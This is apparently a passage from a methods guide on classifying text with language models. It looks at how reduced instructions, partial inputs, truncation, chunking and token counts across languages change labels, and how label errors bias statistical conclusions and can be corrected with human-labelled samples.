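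A high score on partial input shows that a model could predict many labels without the missing part, but a model that receives the whole input may still use all of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They selected items that a simple model or a hypothesis-only model had got right, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a lush green field. After they changed the setting to the Sahara, the premise implied the hypothesis.

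One researcher edited 300 items from SNLI and 300 from a related task, and the other researcher labelled them without seeing the intended answers. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same labels as before and get nearly all of these items wrong. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained on the original sentence pairs, correctly labelled about 73% of the edited SNLI items and 75% of the others, so it must have used the rewritten sentences.

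Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model uses its context quite effectively, with accuracy consistently above 70%, but their table shows accuracy of only 42% when an edit changed the correct label from "neither" to "implies". The model also failed on many edited items despite scoring 91% on ordinary SNLI items. The paper's title is therefore too strong, although its main argument holds. A high partial-input score is a reason to test the model further, and rewriting the missing part is a good way to do it.

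With a current language model, an analyst can skip the training and prompt the model with part of each item. This takes less work, but a prompted model relies on its instructions and earlier training, so it may miss patterns specific to the dataset, such as the writers' habits, that a newly trained model can learn. If a prompted model scores poorly on subject lines alone, that is even weaker evidence than a poor score from a newly trained model that the subject lines contain no shortcuts.

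### Stripping the instructions to bare labels

Another reduction keeps the text whole and cuts the instructions to a list of label names. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of bills in the US Congress into 21 policy topics. The codebook puts abortion under civil rights, a convention that can't be inferred from the label names, and the models often classified it under health.

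The researchers tried every combination of three additions to the bare list: descriptions of the labels, notes on difficult cases, and a few examples. The bare list was usually among the worst versions. Adding one component produced most of the improvement, and further additions often helped little or lowered the score.

In the second task, the models judged whether survey answers about the country's main problem were emotional or neutral. The note for this task encouraged them to match the experts' idea of how common each label was. Such a note may only shift the models' threshold for a label, so an analyst should test it separately from the definitions.

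Gunes and colleagues also varied the number of titles in each prompt, up to 1,000. In more than half of the versions of the bills task, some larger batch size was more accurate than classifying one title at a time. A comparison of full and minimal instructions should therefore keep the batches the same, or it will also measure the effect of the other titles in the prompt.

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, ran a larger experiment with newer models, using codebooks from experimental economics. The first task was to decide whether a chat message contains a promise. The other two were to grade how strategically a player reasons, from 0 to 3 in a voting game and from 0 to 5 in coordination games. The shortest instructions described the categories in one line. The full version had detailed definitions, the rules of the game and, for the strategy tasks, the theory behind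 the grades. A third version added the codebook's worked examples (21 for promises, 13 for the voting game and 5 for the coordination games). The table shows accuracy for the strongest and the smallest of the four models.

| Task and model | One line | Full codebook | Codebook and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises, GPT-5.4 | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| Promises, Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1% | 63.3% | 78.5% |
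| Voting game, GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Voting game, Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.1% | 70.8% | 82.8% |
| Coordination games, GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| Coordination games, Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.8% | 64.4% | 68.2% |

The full codebook hardly changed accuracy on promises but raised it by 18 to 34 points on the strategy tasks. Çelebi and Penczynski explain that the models can already recognise a promise, while the theory of strategic levels is specialised and probably rare in their training data. Unlike "2", the label "promise" also has an ordinary meaning.

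These accuracies only loosely bound how many labels changed between the one-line and full versions. For GPT-5.4, at least 34% changed in the voting game, and between 1% and 53% changed on promises.

Adding examples to the one-line instructions made up for much of the missing detail. GPT-5.4 gained 17 points on promises, 37 in the voting game and 20 in the coordination games. On the first two tasks, this short version scored slightly but not significantly higher than the complete codebook with the same examples. The complete codebook did much better (by 11.6 points) only in the coordination games, which had the fewest examples. An analyst who needs short instructions should therefore probably cut explanations before examples.

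Longer reasoning was a less reliable substitute. With one-line instructions, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.5 points on promises and 19.7 points in the coordination games but lowered it by 11.5 points in the voting game. More detailed instructions could also lower accuracy. With reasoning turned on and no examples, GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on promises with one-line instructions and 73% with the full codebook.

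Çelebi and Penczynski recommend a detailed codebook and a frontier model, and the results on the strategy tasks support this well. With the complete codebook and examples, GPT-5.4 reached 82–88% agreement with humans and the other three models reached 68–87%, although the paper gives 82–88% as the range for all four. All these figures are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the tests included only messages on which two annotators agreed. On promises, those annotators had initially agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48), so the tests leave out many difficult messages.

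If changing the formatting or wording of instructions changes the results, the instructions may lack detail. Six of 12 formatting changes significantly affected the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B when it had one-line instructions, but none did when it had the full codebook. Checking for this takes only a few extra runs, although stable results don't prove that the instructions are good.

### What an unchanged label can mean

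Suppose the kitchen shop's model labels a letter "fault" and gives the same label when it sees only the letter's subject line. This result has at least four possible explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining input is sufficient | Human coders label the minimal form without seeing the rest and may answer "unclear" | They choose the same label |
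| The model relies on a superficial cue | Keep the minimal form and rewrite the rest of the text so that the correct label changes | The model keeps its old label for the rewritten text |
| The model falls back on a default label | Run the same instructions with an empty text | The model gives the same label |
| The model has memorised the item | Repeat the test on similar items written after the model's training ended | Labels survive the reduction less often on the new items |

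The first step should be to check whether people can assign the label from the subject line alone. If they can, the model's ability to do so may need no explanation. For example, the subject line "Kettle handle broke off" is enough to assign the label "fault".

The shop could control for superficial cues as Srikanth and Rudinger did, by keeping the subject line "Refund for order 4417" and rewriting the letter so that the customer complains about being charged twice. If the model still answers "fault", it is giving the subject line too much weight. If it switches to "billing", it can use the body of the letter when it is available, even if it guesses from the subject line when the body is missing. For bare instructions, an analyst can similarly swap the definitions of two labels while keeping their names, as Mishra and colleagues did, to see whether the model follows the names or the definitions.

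A classifier can look very stable because it gives nearly every input the same default label. In the full test by Hida and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku had an accuracy of 61.1% on one review in all five runs. This is exactly the share of papers that the human reviewers had excluded, so the model probably excluded every paper. On the other review, Llama 4 Scout had an accuracy of 68% but an F1 score of only 0.04, because it excluded nearly every paper. GPT-3.5 seems to have included nearly every paper in that review, since its accuracy was 37%, close to the 32% it would have got by including all of them.

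An empty input reveals such defaults directly. The analyst keeps the instructions and layout of the prompt, leaves out the text and records the label over repeated runs. The analyst also changes the order of the labels between runs, because the model may simply choose the first one. The result helps to interpret the main test. Suppose the shop's model labels 500 of 1,000 full letters as "fault", and 620 of the 1,000 labels stay the same when it sees only the subject lines. With an empty text, it always answers "fault". If it also gave that answer to every subject line, 500 labels would stay the same even if the model used none of the words in the subject lines.

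The shop should therefore count the two groups separately. If 480 of the 500 "fault" labels stayed the same but only 140 of the other 500 did, the subject lines preserved 28% of the labels that could not be due to the default. That 28% is a much better guide to the value of the subject lines than the overall 62%.

An empty input can also fail to reveal a model's default label, because the model may answer "unclear" when the text is missing but "fault" when the text is a vague subject line. A second control should therefore use a text that looks normal but gives no information about the label, such as "Message about my order". An answer of "fault" to this text would reveal the default.

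Memorisation matters most for public datasets and well-known texts. If a model saw a paper during training, it may draw on the contents of the abstract even when given only the title. Hida and colleagues' models may have done this for some of the published papers, in which case removing the abstract could reduce accuracy more on new papers.

The survey answers in Gunes and colleagues' second task partly control for this. Researchers labelled them after GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had finished training, so the models can't have memorised the labels. But the answers come from surveys over several decades, and the survey organisation had posted them online, so the models may have seen the texts. New texts rule out both possibilities, as long as they are otherwise similar to the old ones.

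## Truncating texts to fit a length limit

Truncation drops all text beyond a certain position, unlike screening a paper by its title and abstract, which drops text by the type of section. The effect of truncation therefore depends on where the words that determine the classification appear. The largest current models accept up to a million tokens, enough for almost any letter, post or article, but many pipelines still truncate their texts.

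### Where cuts still happen

One reason for truncating texts is that many classifiers are encoders, a smaller kind of language model that turns a text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing an answer. Encoders need little computing power to run and are accurate once trained on enough labelled texts. As Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Token Limits*, most accept only 512 tokens, including two that mark the start and end of the text. A standard encoder compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

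Generative models that organisations run on their own hardware often have length limits too, many of them between 512 and 32,000 tokens according to *ChunkRank* (2026), a tool for splitting texts. Analysts may prefer to send less text even when all of it would fit. In *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks*, Cabrera-Diego (2025) gives cost, speed and privacy as reasons for not sending whole legal documents to a large model.

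The most troublesome cuts are the ones nobody chose. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, studied Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Its default limit of 512 tokens covers the question and the answer options as well as the text. If L is the limit and h the number of tokens in the question and options, the text gets

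L − h − 1

tokens, and the software drops the rest from the end without an error message. The five questions in the study left room for 444 to 485 tokens of text, but a question with many long options can leave as few as 319. A longer codebook therefore shortens the text, and a comparison of full and minimal instructions under a fixed limit may partly measure truncation.

Khan and T placed a short passage that determined the label at different points in documents of about 1,800 tokens. When the passage fell beyond the length limit, Laya chose the correct label 26.4% of the time, compared with 27.0% for guessing. Its average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had received the passage, so a confidence threshold would not have detected the missing passage. The software records that it has cut a text, but it does this even when the lost part is irrelevant. The documents were synthetic and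 a language model wrote the labels, so the accuracies are weak evidence of performance on real documents. However, the position of the cut can be calculated in the same way for any text.

Developers can miss truncation for a long time. *ItColBERT* (2026) describes a search model for Italian that had weak results on one collection. Its developers planned to train it further, then counted tokens and found that every document in the collection exceeded the 512-token limit. The model had processed only 20.2% of the text, while the keyword search they compared it with had used all of it.

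### Keeping the start, the end or both

Software that has to fit a text into k tokens can keep the first k, the last k, or k/2 from each end. The label can depend on which part it keeps. The kettle letter has 51 words, including the subject line. The next table shows what remains if the limit allows about half of them.

| Part kept | Remaining text | Label it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Subject: Refund for order 4417. On 3 March I ordered a kettle from your shop. It arrived nine days late. I could have lived with that | delivery |
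| End | that, but the first time I boiled water in it the handle came off and I scalded my hand. I want my money back. R. Meyer | fault |
| Both ends | Subject: Refund for order 4417. On 3 March I ordered a kettle from […] off and I scalded my hand. I want my money back. R. Meyer | fault |

Keeping the end works here only because this customer put the main complaint last. The best part to keep depends on the kind of document and the label. News reports usually open with their subject, while court judgments often give the outcome at the end.

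If the short passage that decides the label is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, none of the three methods has an advantage. A cut that keeps a share s of the text keeps the passage with a probability of about s. In one of Arjmandi's tests, the model has to find one exchange in a long conversation. After software had removed the middle and kept 75%, 50% or 25% of the text, the exchange was still there in 74%, 52% and 26% of the samples. If a label depends on two separate passages whose positions are independent, both survive with a probability of s², or about 6% when a quarter of the text remains.

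Another option is to pick pieces at random. Cabrera-Diego trained an encoder to sort legal documents into 18 types, such as contracts, treaties and witness statements, from randomly chosen pieces of at most 128 tokens. Over 30 runs with different random pieces, the median weighted F1 score was 0.871 with 20 pieces per document and 0.898 with 62. This works because almost any page of a treaty can be recognized as part of a treaty. It would work badly for finding a single clause, because a quarter of the documents had at least 160 paragraphs, and 20 random pieces out of 160 include any particular one only 12.5% of the time.

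### Splitting a text into chunks

Chunking keeps the whole text. The software splits it into pieces that fit the limit, the model labels each piece, and a rule combines those labels into one for the document. Pieces often overlap by a few sentences so that a boundary does not cut a passage in two.

Overlap does not help when the evidence is spread out. *ChunkRank* compared splitting with giving Claude Haiku 4.5 the whole document. On questions that needed one passage, the model scored 36.0 with splitting and 35.0 without, a difference that could easily be chance. On questions that combined facts from different places, it scored 34.6 with splitting and 55.1 without. For this second test, the researchers deliberately split fairly short documents into pieces of 256 tokens, so the result shows that splitting can hurt, but not how much it usually does.

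The combining rule matters as much as the model. Suppose a lawyer wants every document that mentions a bribe, and the rule is to label a document positive if any chunk is positive. If the model wrongly flags a share f of irrelevant chunks and its errors are independent, a document with m irrelevant chunks gets a false positive with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m.

With f = 2% and 20 chunks, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. To get back to 2% per document, the model could wrongly flag only about one chunk in a thousand.

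A stricter rule reduces false positives but may miss relevant documents. The next table assumes that the model recognises a relevant chunk 80% of the time.

| Document is positive if | False positives, no relevant chunk | Documents found, one relevant chunk |
|---|---|---|
| any chunk is positive | 33% | 86% |
| at least two chunks are positive | 6% | 27% |
| more than half are positive | almost 0% | almost 0% |

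The 86% in the first row exceeds 80% because a false alarm elsewhere in the document sometimes makes up for a miss. A majority rule suits a label that describes the whole document, such as its main topic or overall tone, but is useless for finding one passage. In practice, errors are rarely independent. If the model misreads a term that appears throughout a document, it may wrongly flag many of the chunks, so the false-positive rate under the first rule would usually lie between 2% and 33%.

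Under that rule, the rate also rises with document length, from about 10% for 5 chunks to 64% for 50 chunks. An analyst comparing short and long documents could mistake this increase for a real difference between them.

Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, tested whether models judge shorter pieces better by chunking abstracts that already fitted easily within the length limit. The abstracts came from 15 reviews of drug treatments and averaged roughly 180 to 270 words. Each was labelled by whether an expert had kept it for further reading. The researchers split each abstract into pieces of at most 800 characters, probably two or three in most cases. Four open models from 2024 answered yes or no for each piece, and the average of the answers became the abstract's score.

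The table gives two measures. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the final labels match the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) measures how well the scores rank relevant abstracts above irrelevant ones.

| Prompt | MCC, whole | MCC, chunks | AUPRC, whole | AUPRC, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
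| No examples | 0.171 | 0.179 | 0.363 | 0.246 |
| Three examples | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.476 | 0.241 |

Chunking hardly affected the quality of the labels but seems to have made the ranking much worse. However, the comparison is unfair to chunking because the scores were calculated differently. The score for a whole abstract was the model's probability of answering yes, which can take any value between 0 and 1, while an abstract in two pieces could only score 0, 0.5 or 1. Such coarse scores rank poorly. In another experiment by Proboszcz and Cichosz, whole abstracts with plain yes-or-no answers had an AUPRC of only 0.228, so the coarse scores could explain the entire drop in the tests without examples. Averaging the probabilities for the pieces would have been a better test. Proboszcz and Cichosz are still right that chunking was not worth its extra cost here.

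Splitting a text into chunks can give better accuracy than truncating it. Running Laya on overlapping or successive windows of 312 tokens raised accuracy by 11.9 points over the default truncation, but required six to eleven runs per document. Chunking was also 7.8 points more accurate than raising the limit to 2,048 tokens, because the released model handled long inputs badly. A version that Khan and T had trained on long documents gained 21.6 points from the higher limit alone.

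### When the opening is enough

Sebők and colleagues tested truncation directly, using a codebook of 21 policy topics such as health, defence and education. They trained three copies of Longformer, an encoder built for longer texts, with input limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The 40,000 test texts were mostly speeches, news reports and laws in five European languages, and all had at least 512 tokens. The weighted F1 score was 0.76 at every limit.

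They conclude that the limit made no significant difference, but the scores were so close that they did not run a significance test. With 40,000 texts, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. In another of their experiments, scores of 0.75 and 0.76 gave a p-value of about 0.00002. A better conclusion is that any difference in overall performance was too small to matter for most purposes.

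The labels may still have changed. The study does not report how many did, but if accuracy was also about 76%, anywhere from none to 48% of the labels could differ between two limits. Some of those changes would come from training three separate models rather than from truncation.

It is also unclear how much text the cuts removed. About 83% of the data had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so the highest limit left most texts whole. At the lowest limit, a text of 600 tokens lost only its last 15%. The result therefore provides little evidence about bills of several hundred pages, which partly motivated the study.

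Policy topics are also relatively easy to identify in truncated texts, because a speech about hospitals usually mentions them early and throughout. But truncation can remove the only evidence for a label that depends on one late passage, such as whether a contract renews automatically. Suppose 5% of contracts contain a renewal clause, which is equally likely to appear anywhere, and truncation keeps only the first quarter of each contract. Even a perfect classifier would miss three quarters of the clauses, but its accuracy would fall by less than 4 percentage points because most contracts have no such clause.

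Another of Arjmandi's tests shows that an overall property of a text survives truncation much better than the single exchange does. The task was to find the most or least frequent category in a long list of items. When software kept only a quarter of the list, the correct answer for that quarter matched the answer for the full list in 73% of the samples, compared with a 26% survival rate for the single exchange. The match rate was only 94% even with nothing removed, so the measure itself has some error.

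### Lost evidence and the effect of length

Shortening a text removes information, but the reduced length alone may also make a model perform better or worse. To separate these two effects, Arjmandi shortened the same samples in two ways, once by removing the middle regardless of its content and once by removing only irrelevant material. In the main test, BABILong, the model answers questions about simple statements, such as who went to which room, scattered through text from novels. The table shows the share of 240 questions that each of two models answered correctly.

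| Model | Blind removal: full text | Blind removal: 25% kept | Irrelevant text only: full text | Irrelevant text only: 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.717 | 0.283 | 0.725 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.921 | 0.308 | 0.933 | 0.950 |

Removing text blindly lowered Opus's score by 43 points and GPT-5.5's by 61 points, while removing the irrelevant text did not lower either score. The full-text scores differ slightly between the two methods, apparently because the models ran twice on the same input.

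The two methods did not always remove the same amount of text, because a quarter of the samples contained no text from novels for the second method to remove. But blind removal also lowered scores more when there was plenty of text from novels. On the simplest questions with 32,000 tokens of text, Opus's score fell from 0.95 to 0.30 with blind removal and only from 1.00 to 0.95 with the second method.

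Arjmandi attributes the losses to blind removal, which kept all the factual statements in only 0.8% of the samples. This overstates how often the answer was lost, since a question may need only one or two of the statements. Both models still scored about 0.3, presumably because some answers remained in the text and others could be guessed from a short list of rooms.

These are retrieval and reasoning tasks, so the size of the losses does not carry over to classification, where evidence for a label is often repeated. The same design can still be used for classification. An analyst can ask coders to mark the passages that support each label, then compare a cut made without regard to those passages with a cut of the same length that spares them. If only the first cut changes the labels, the cause is lost evidence.

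Researchers disagree about whether input length itself harms performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that five models performed 13.9% to 85% worse on maths, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information. In one version of the experiment, the researchers hid the extra tokens so they could not distract the model, but kept the gap that those tokens left in the position numbering.

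*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026, not the Liu who tested reworded instructions) challenges that method. It had small open models find a four-digit code in a longer text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler visible, Qwen2.5-1.5B was still right 96–99% of the time. Hiding the same filler cut its accuracy to about 50%, probably because this left an unnatural gap in positions. Accuracy fell to 11–21% when the text contained similar statements in the same format, some of which gave a different code for the same item.

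The way a language model weighs its input helps to explain this. The share of attention that goes to the evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)),

where s* is the score of the evidence and sⱼ are the scores of the other tokens. If the evidence scores 10 and 30,000 neutral tokens score −2 each, the evidence still gets 84% of the attention. Five rivals that also score 10 would reduce it to 17% without any filler at all. A real model combines many such calculations, but Liu found that the measured share predicted failures far better than length did.

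That experiment used models of at most 3 billion parameters and a single search task, and Liu leaves open whether length harms reasoning. Evidence from larger models suggests that it does. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), putting a long passage of Shakespeare before olympiad maths problems lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.5% to 67.8%. Both models also wrote much shorter reasoning, with gpt-oss-120b's about half as long.

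Length alone probably has little effect on classification when the label is obvious and the rest of the text is neutral. It is more likely to matter when the model has to reason or when some passages fit other labels. For example, a long complaint about a broken kettle may also discuss delivery and billing, and truncation could improve classification by removing those passages.

A third version of each text helps to separate the effects. Alongside the full and truncated texts, the analyst makes a padded one, in which neutral text of the same length replaces the part that truncation removes. If the accuracies are a_full, a_cut and a_pad, then

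a_cut − a_full = (a_pad − a_full) + (a_cut − a_pad).

The difference in accuracy between the full text and the truncated text padded back to the original length measures the effect of losing content. The difference between the padded and unpadded versions of the truncated text measures the effect of shortening the input while keeping the same useful content. With accuracies of 85% for the full text, 77% for the padded text and 79% for the truncated text, losing content lowered accuracy by 8 points and shortening the input raised it by 2. The 8-point drop combines the effects of losing evidence and losing distracting text, which can be separated only if those passages are marked.

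The padding should be ordinary prose that supports none of the labels, not blank space. In one of Liu's tests with 4,096 tokens of padding, exam accuracy fell from 59.1% to 57.5% with neutral text but to 36.0% with blank space. Some models lose much more accuracy even with neutral text. Laya's fell from 60% to 38% when 100 tokens of office notices preceded the deciding passage.

### The same limit in different languages

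A fixed limit can cut a translation but not the original. Let n be the number of tokens in the English text, r the number of tokens the translation needs for each English token, and L the room for the text. If rn is larger than L, the share of the translation that remains is

L / (rn).

Suppose the limit is 480 tokens and the English text has exactly 480. In a language with r = 2, the translation has 960 tokens, and truncation removes half of it. If the kettle letter just fitted in English, its translation into this language would probably be cut off around "I could have lived with that". Its label would then change from "fault" to "delivery", even if the translation were perfect.

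Several languages have ratios close to 2. The next table gives figures for the tokenizer OpenAI uses for GPT-5. The Marathi figures come from Arimbur and colleagues, and those for the African languages come from *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026). The last column assumes that the English text exactly fills the limit.

| Language | Ratio to English | Share of the translation that fits |
|---|---|---|
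| Marathi | 1.82 | 55% |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 54% |
| Bambara | 1.98 | 51% |
| Luganda | 2.07 | 48% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 14% |

Arimbur and colleagues divide the total tokens in the translated sentences by the total in the English ones, which gives the r that the formula needs. Somide instead compares tokens per word and treats the result as the ratio for the same meaning, which is correct only if the translation has as many words as the English. Zulu often uses one word where English uses several. Its ratio per word is 2.26, but if a translation had 20% fewer words than the original, r would be only about 1.8.

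*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports averages of 1.23 tokens per word in English, 2.71 in Hungarian and 3.09 in Greek, and the same caution applies to these figures. Comparing models on the same text avoids the problem, because the words are identical. Greek took 2.29 tokens per word with Llama 4 Maverick and 5.73 with Qwen3, so a Greek text that just fits a token limit with Llama 4 Maverick could lose more than half its length under the same limit with Qwen3. Newer models can also differ widely. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tested models in 30 languages, found that Claude Opus 4.8 uses about 50% more tokens per word than the median model.

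It is therefore best to count tokens for the actual texts and model. This is possible even when the tokenizer is secret. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) counted the tokens in 7,991 sentences with Anthropic's free token-counting service and subtracted the 7 tokens that the service adds to each message.

An analyst can keep truncation out of a translation check by using only texts that fit in every language, or by shortening the originals at a sentence boundary before translating them. Chunking does not remove the problem, because a text that fills 20 chunks fills 40 when translated into a language with r = 2. If any positive chunk makes the document positive, the false-positive rate in the earlier example rises from 33% to 55%, even if the model is equally good in both languages.

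### Testing the texts that get cut

Testing on a random sample of texts can hide the harm that truncation does to the long ones. If a share q of the texts exceeds the limit and truncation changes the labels of a share c of those, the changed-label rate for the whole collection is q × c, leaving aside noise between runs. With 5% of the texts over the limit and 40% of their labels changed, the overall rate is 2%. Accuracy can then fall by at most 2 percentage points, so with a large enough sample, truncation would pass an equivalence test with a margin of, say, 3 points.

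In the extreme case, a sample contains no texts long enough to be truncated. The longest of the 1,221 texts in Khan and T's ordinary test sets had 312 tokens, so the default limit and a higher one would have given identical results.

The analyst should first subtract the length of the instructions from the token limit, then count the tokens in every text with the model's tokenizer and sample only from the texts over the remaining limit. A random sample of 500 from the whole collection above would contain only about 25 of these texts, and if 10 of them changed, the 95% interval for c would run from about 21% to 61%. If the same share changed in a sample of 300 texts over the limit, the interval would narrow to about 34% to 46%.

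The sample should also cover different amounts of loss, since a text that loses its last sentence and one that loses 90% of its length both count as truncated. Reporting results by the share of text removed shows where labels start to fail. Reporting them by document type also helps. If the long texts are mostly court judgments, truncation may spoil the labels for nearly all the judgments while barely affecting the results for the whole collection.

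## Designing, reporting and interpreting a check

Researchers usually collect labels to count them, compare groups or fit a regression. Translating, reducing or truncating the input may change some labels, and this may or may not change the result of the analysis. A useful check therefore also compares the results of the analysis with and without the change to the input.

### How often label errors change a conclusion

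Baumann and colleagues measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels, treated that result as the truth, and repeated the test with each set of model labels.

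They distinguish four errors:

- **Type I:** the model's labels show a significant difference, but the human labels do not.
- **Type II:** the human labels show a significant difference, but the model's labels do not.
- **Type S (sign):** both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- **Type M (magnitude):** both show a significant difference in the same direction, but of different sizes.

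The overall risk is the average of two error rates: the Type I rate when the human labels show no difference, and the combined Type II and Type S rate when they show one. The Type M column gives the average error in the size of the difference.

| Labels from | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S | Type M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 48.2% |
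| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Random choice | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | – |

These figures partly reflect how the study defines an error. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts a false discovery, although the two results are almost the same. The Type I error rate approaches 70% near the 0.05 threshold, but a second sample of human-labelled texts would also often give a p-value on the other side of the threshold from the first. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that their estimates hold up in further tests. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

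High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The study also found no link between the risk of a wrong conclusion and agreement among human coders. This is weak evidence because the researchers had removed texts on which coders disagreed, so the recorded agreement was perfect for most of the tasks where they could measure it.

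The choice of model and prompt also gives a researcher a way to cheat. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. A robustness check creates the same opportunity, because someone who runs eight versions of a text can publish the most convenient result.

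Labels from newer models can still reverse a finding. Yue and Vance asked whether comments become more toxic deeper in a thread of replies. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points per level when humans label them but rises by 0.93 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 does, largely because replies use the word "you" more often. In samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion than the human labels 70% to 100% of the time.

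### How changed labels move a result

The effect of changed labels depends on the direction of the changes and on which texts they affect. Suppose a shop has 1,000 letters from each of two countries, and 300 in each group are about faults. It translates only the second group, which causes the classifier to miss 100 of the letters about faults in that group without wrongly labelling any others as faults. The shop then finds a highly significant difference of 10 percentage points between the countries, although their true rates are the same.

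Label changes that balance out cause a different problem. Suppose the shop wants to know whether customers who report a fault are more likely to stop buying. It has 1,000 letters, 300 of them about faults. Half of those 300 customers stopped buying, compared with 20% of the other 700. Translating the letters changes 90 labels from "fault" to something else and 90 other labels to "fault", regardless of which customers stopped buying.

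| | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled "fault" | 30% | 30% |
| Customers lost, "fault" letters | 50% | 41% |
| Customers lost, other letters | 20% | 24% |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The share of fault letters is exactly right, but the difference in lost customers has shrunk from 30 points to 17.

Yue and Vance prove a formula that covers both cases. Let L be a difference between groups, or a slope, calculated from the human labels, and let H and F again be the shares of positive and negative texts that the model labels positive. The model's labels then give

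(H − F) × L + S₁ + S₀.

S₁ and S₀ measure how the model's hits and false alarms vary between the groups. If they do not vary, both terms are zero on average and the errors only shrink the measured difference. In the balanced example, H − F is 0.57, so 57% of the true difference remains. Only errors that differ between groups can create or reverse a difference. A shift that affects one language more than another can therefore seriously distort a comparison of languages.

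Overall agreement does not reveal such errors. In Yue and Vance's data, a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the human raters could still produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. Better labels can also make the result worse. Adding eight worked examples to Haiku's prompt raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but increased the error in the slope by 0.29 points. The textbook correction, which divides the result by H − F, more than doubled Haiku's false rise, to 2.02 points, because it assumes the errors are the same everywhere.

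Since models make different errors, the result may also depend on which one a researcher happens to choose, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out.

### Correcting an estimate with human labels

A random sample of human labels can remove the bias without any assumption about the model's errors. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method. The analyst has model labels for all texts and human labels for a random sample of n. The estimated share of positive texts is

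human share in the sample + λ × (model share in the other texts − model share in the sample).

With λ = 1, the estimate is the model's share plus the average difference between human and model labels in the sample. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how closely the human and model labels are related, and the analyst can estimate it from the sample.

In the earlier translation example, 20% of the texts are positive. The model finds half of them but also flags 8.75% of the negative ones, so it labels 17% of all texts positive. Suppose people label 500 texts, another 10,000 have only model labels, and the rates among the 500 happen to match these exactly.

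| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 17% | ± 0.7 points |
| 500 human labels only | 20% | ± 3.5 points |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 20% | ± 3.7 points |
| Correction with the best λ (0.45) | 20% | ± 3.2 points |

The model's own interval is very narrow and does not contain the true share. The simple correction is unbiased but less precise than the human labels alone. This happens roughly whenever the model's error rate, here 17%, exceeds p(1 − p), where p is the true share, here 16%. For a label that applies to 5% of the texts, it happens when the model mislabels more than about 5% of all the texts.

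*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) expresses the gain as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a model. Here, 500 human labels with the best λ give the same precision as 613 without a model.

Chen and colleagues give a rule of thumb for planning. When model labels far outnumber human labels, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model and human labels. In the translation example, R² is 0.31 for the original texts and 0.19 for the translations. Estimating the share to within 3 points takes 683 human labels without a model, 470 with model labels on the originals and 551 with model labels on the translations. Translation lowered accuracy by only 2 points, but it cut the saving in human labels from 31% to 19%.

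Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels. Mixing them with uncorrected model labels gave Type I error rates of 30–38%, while 100 human labels alone gave about 10%. One correction lowered the rate to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixtures, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

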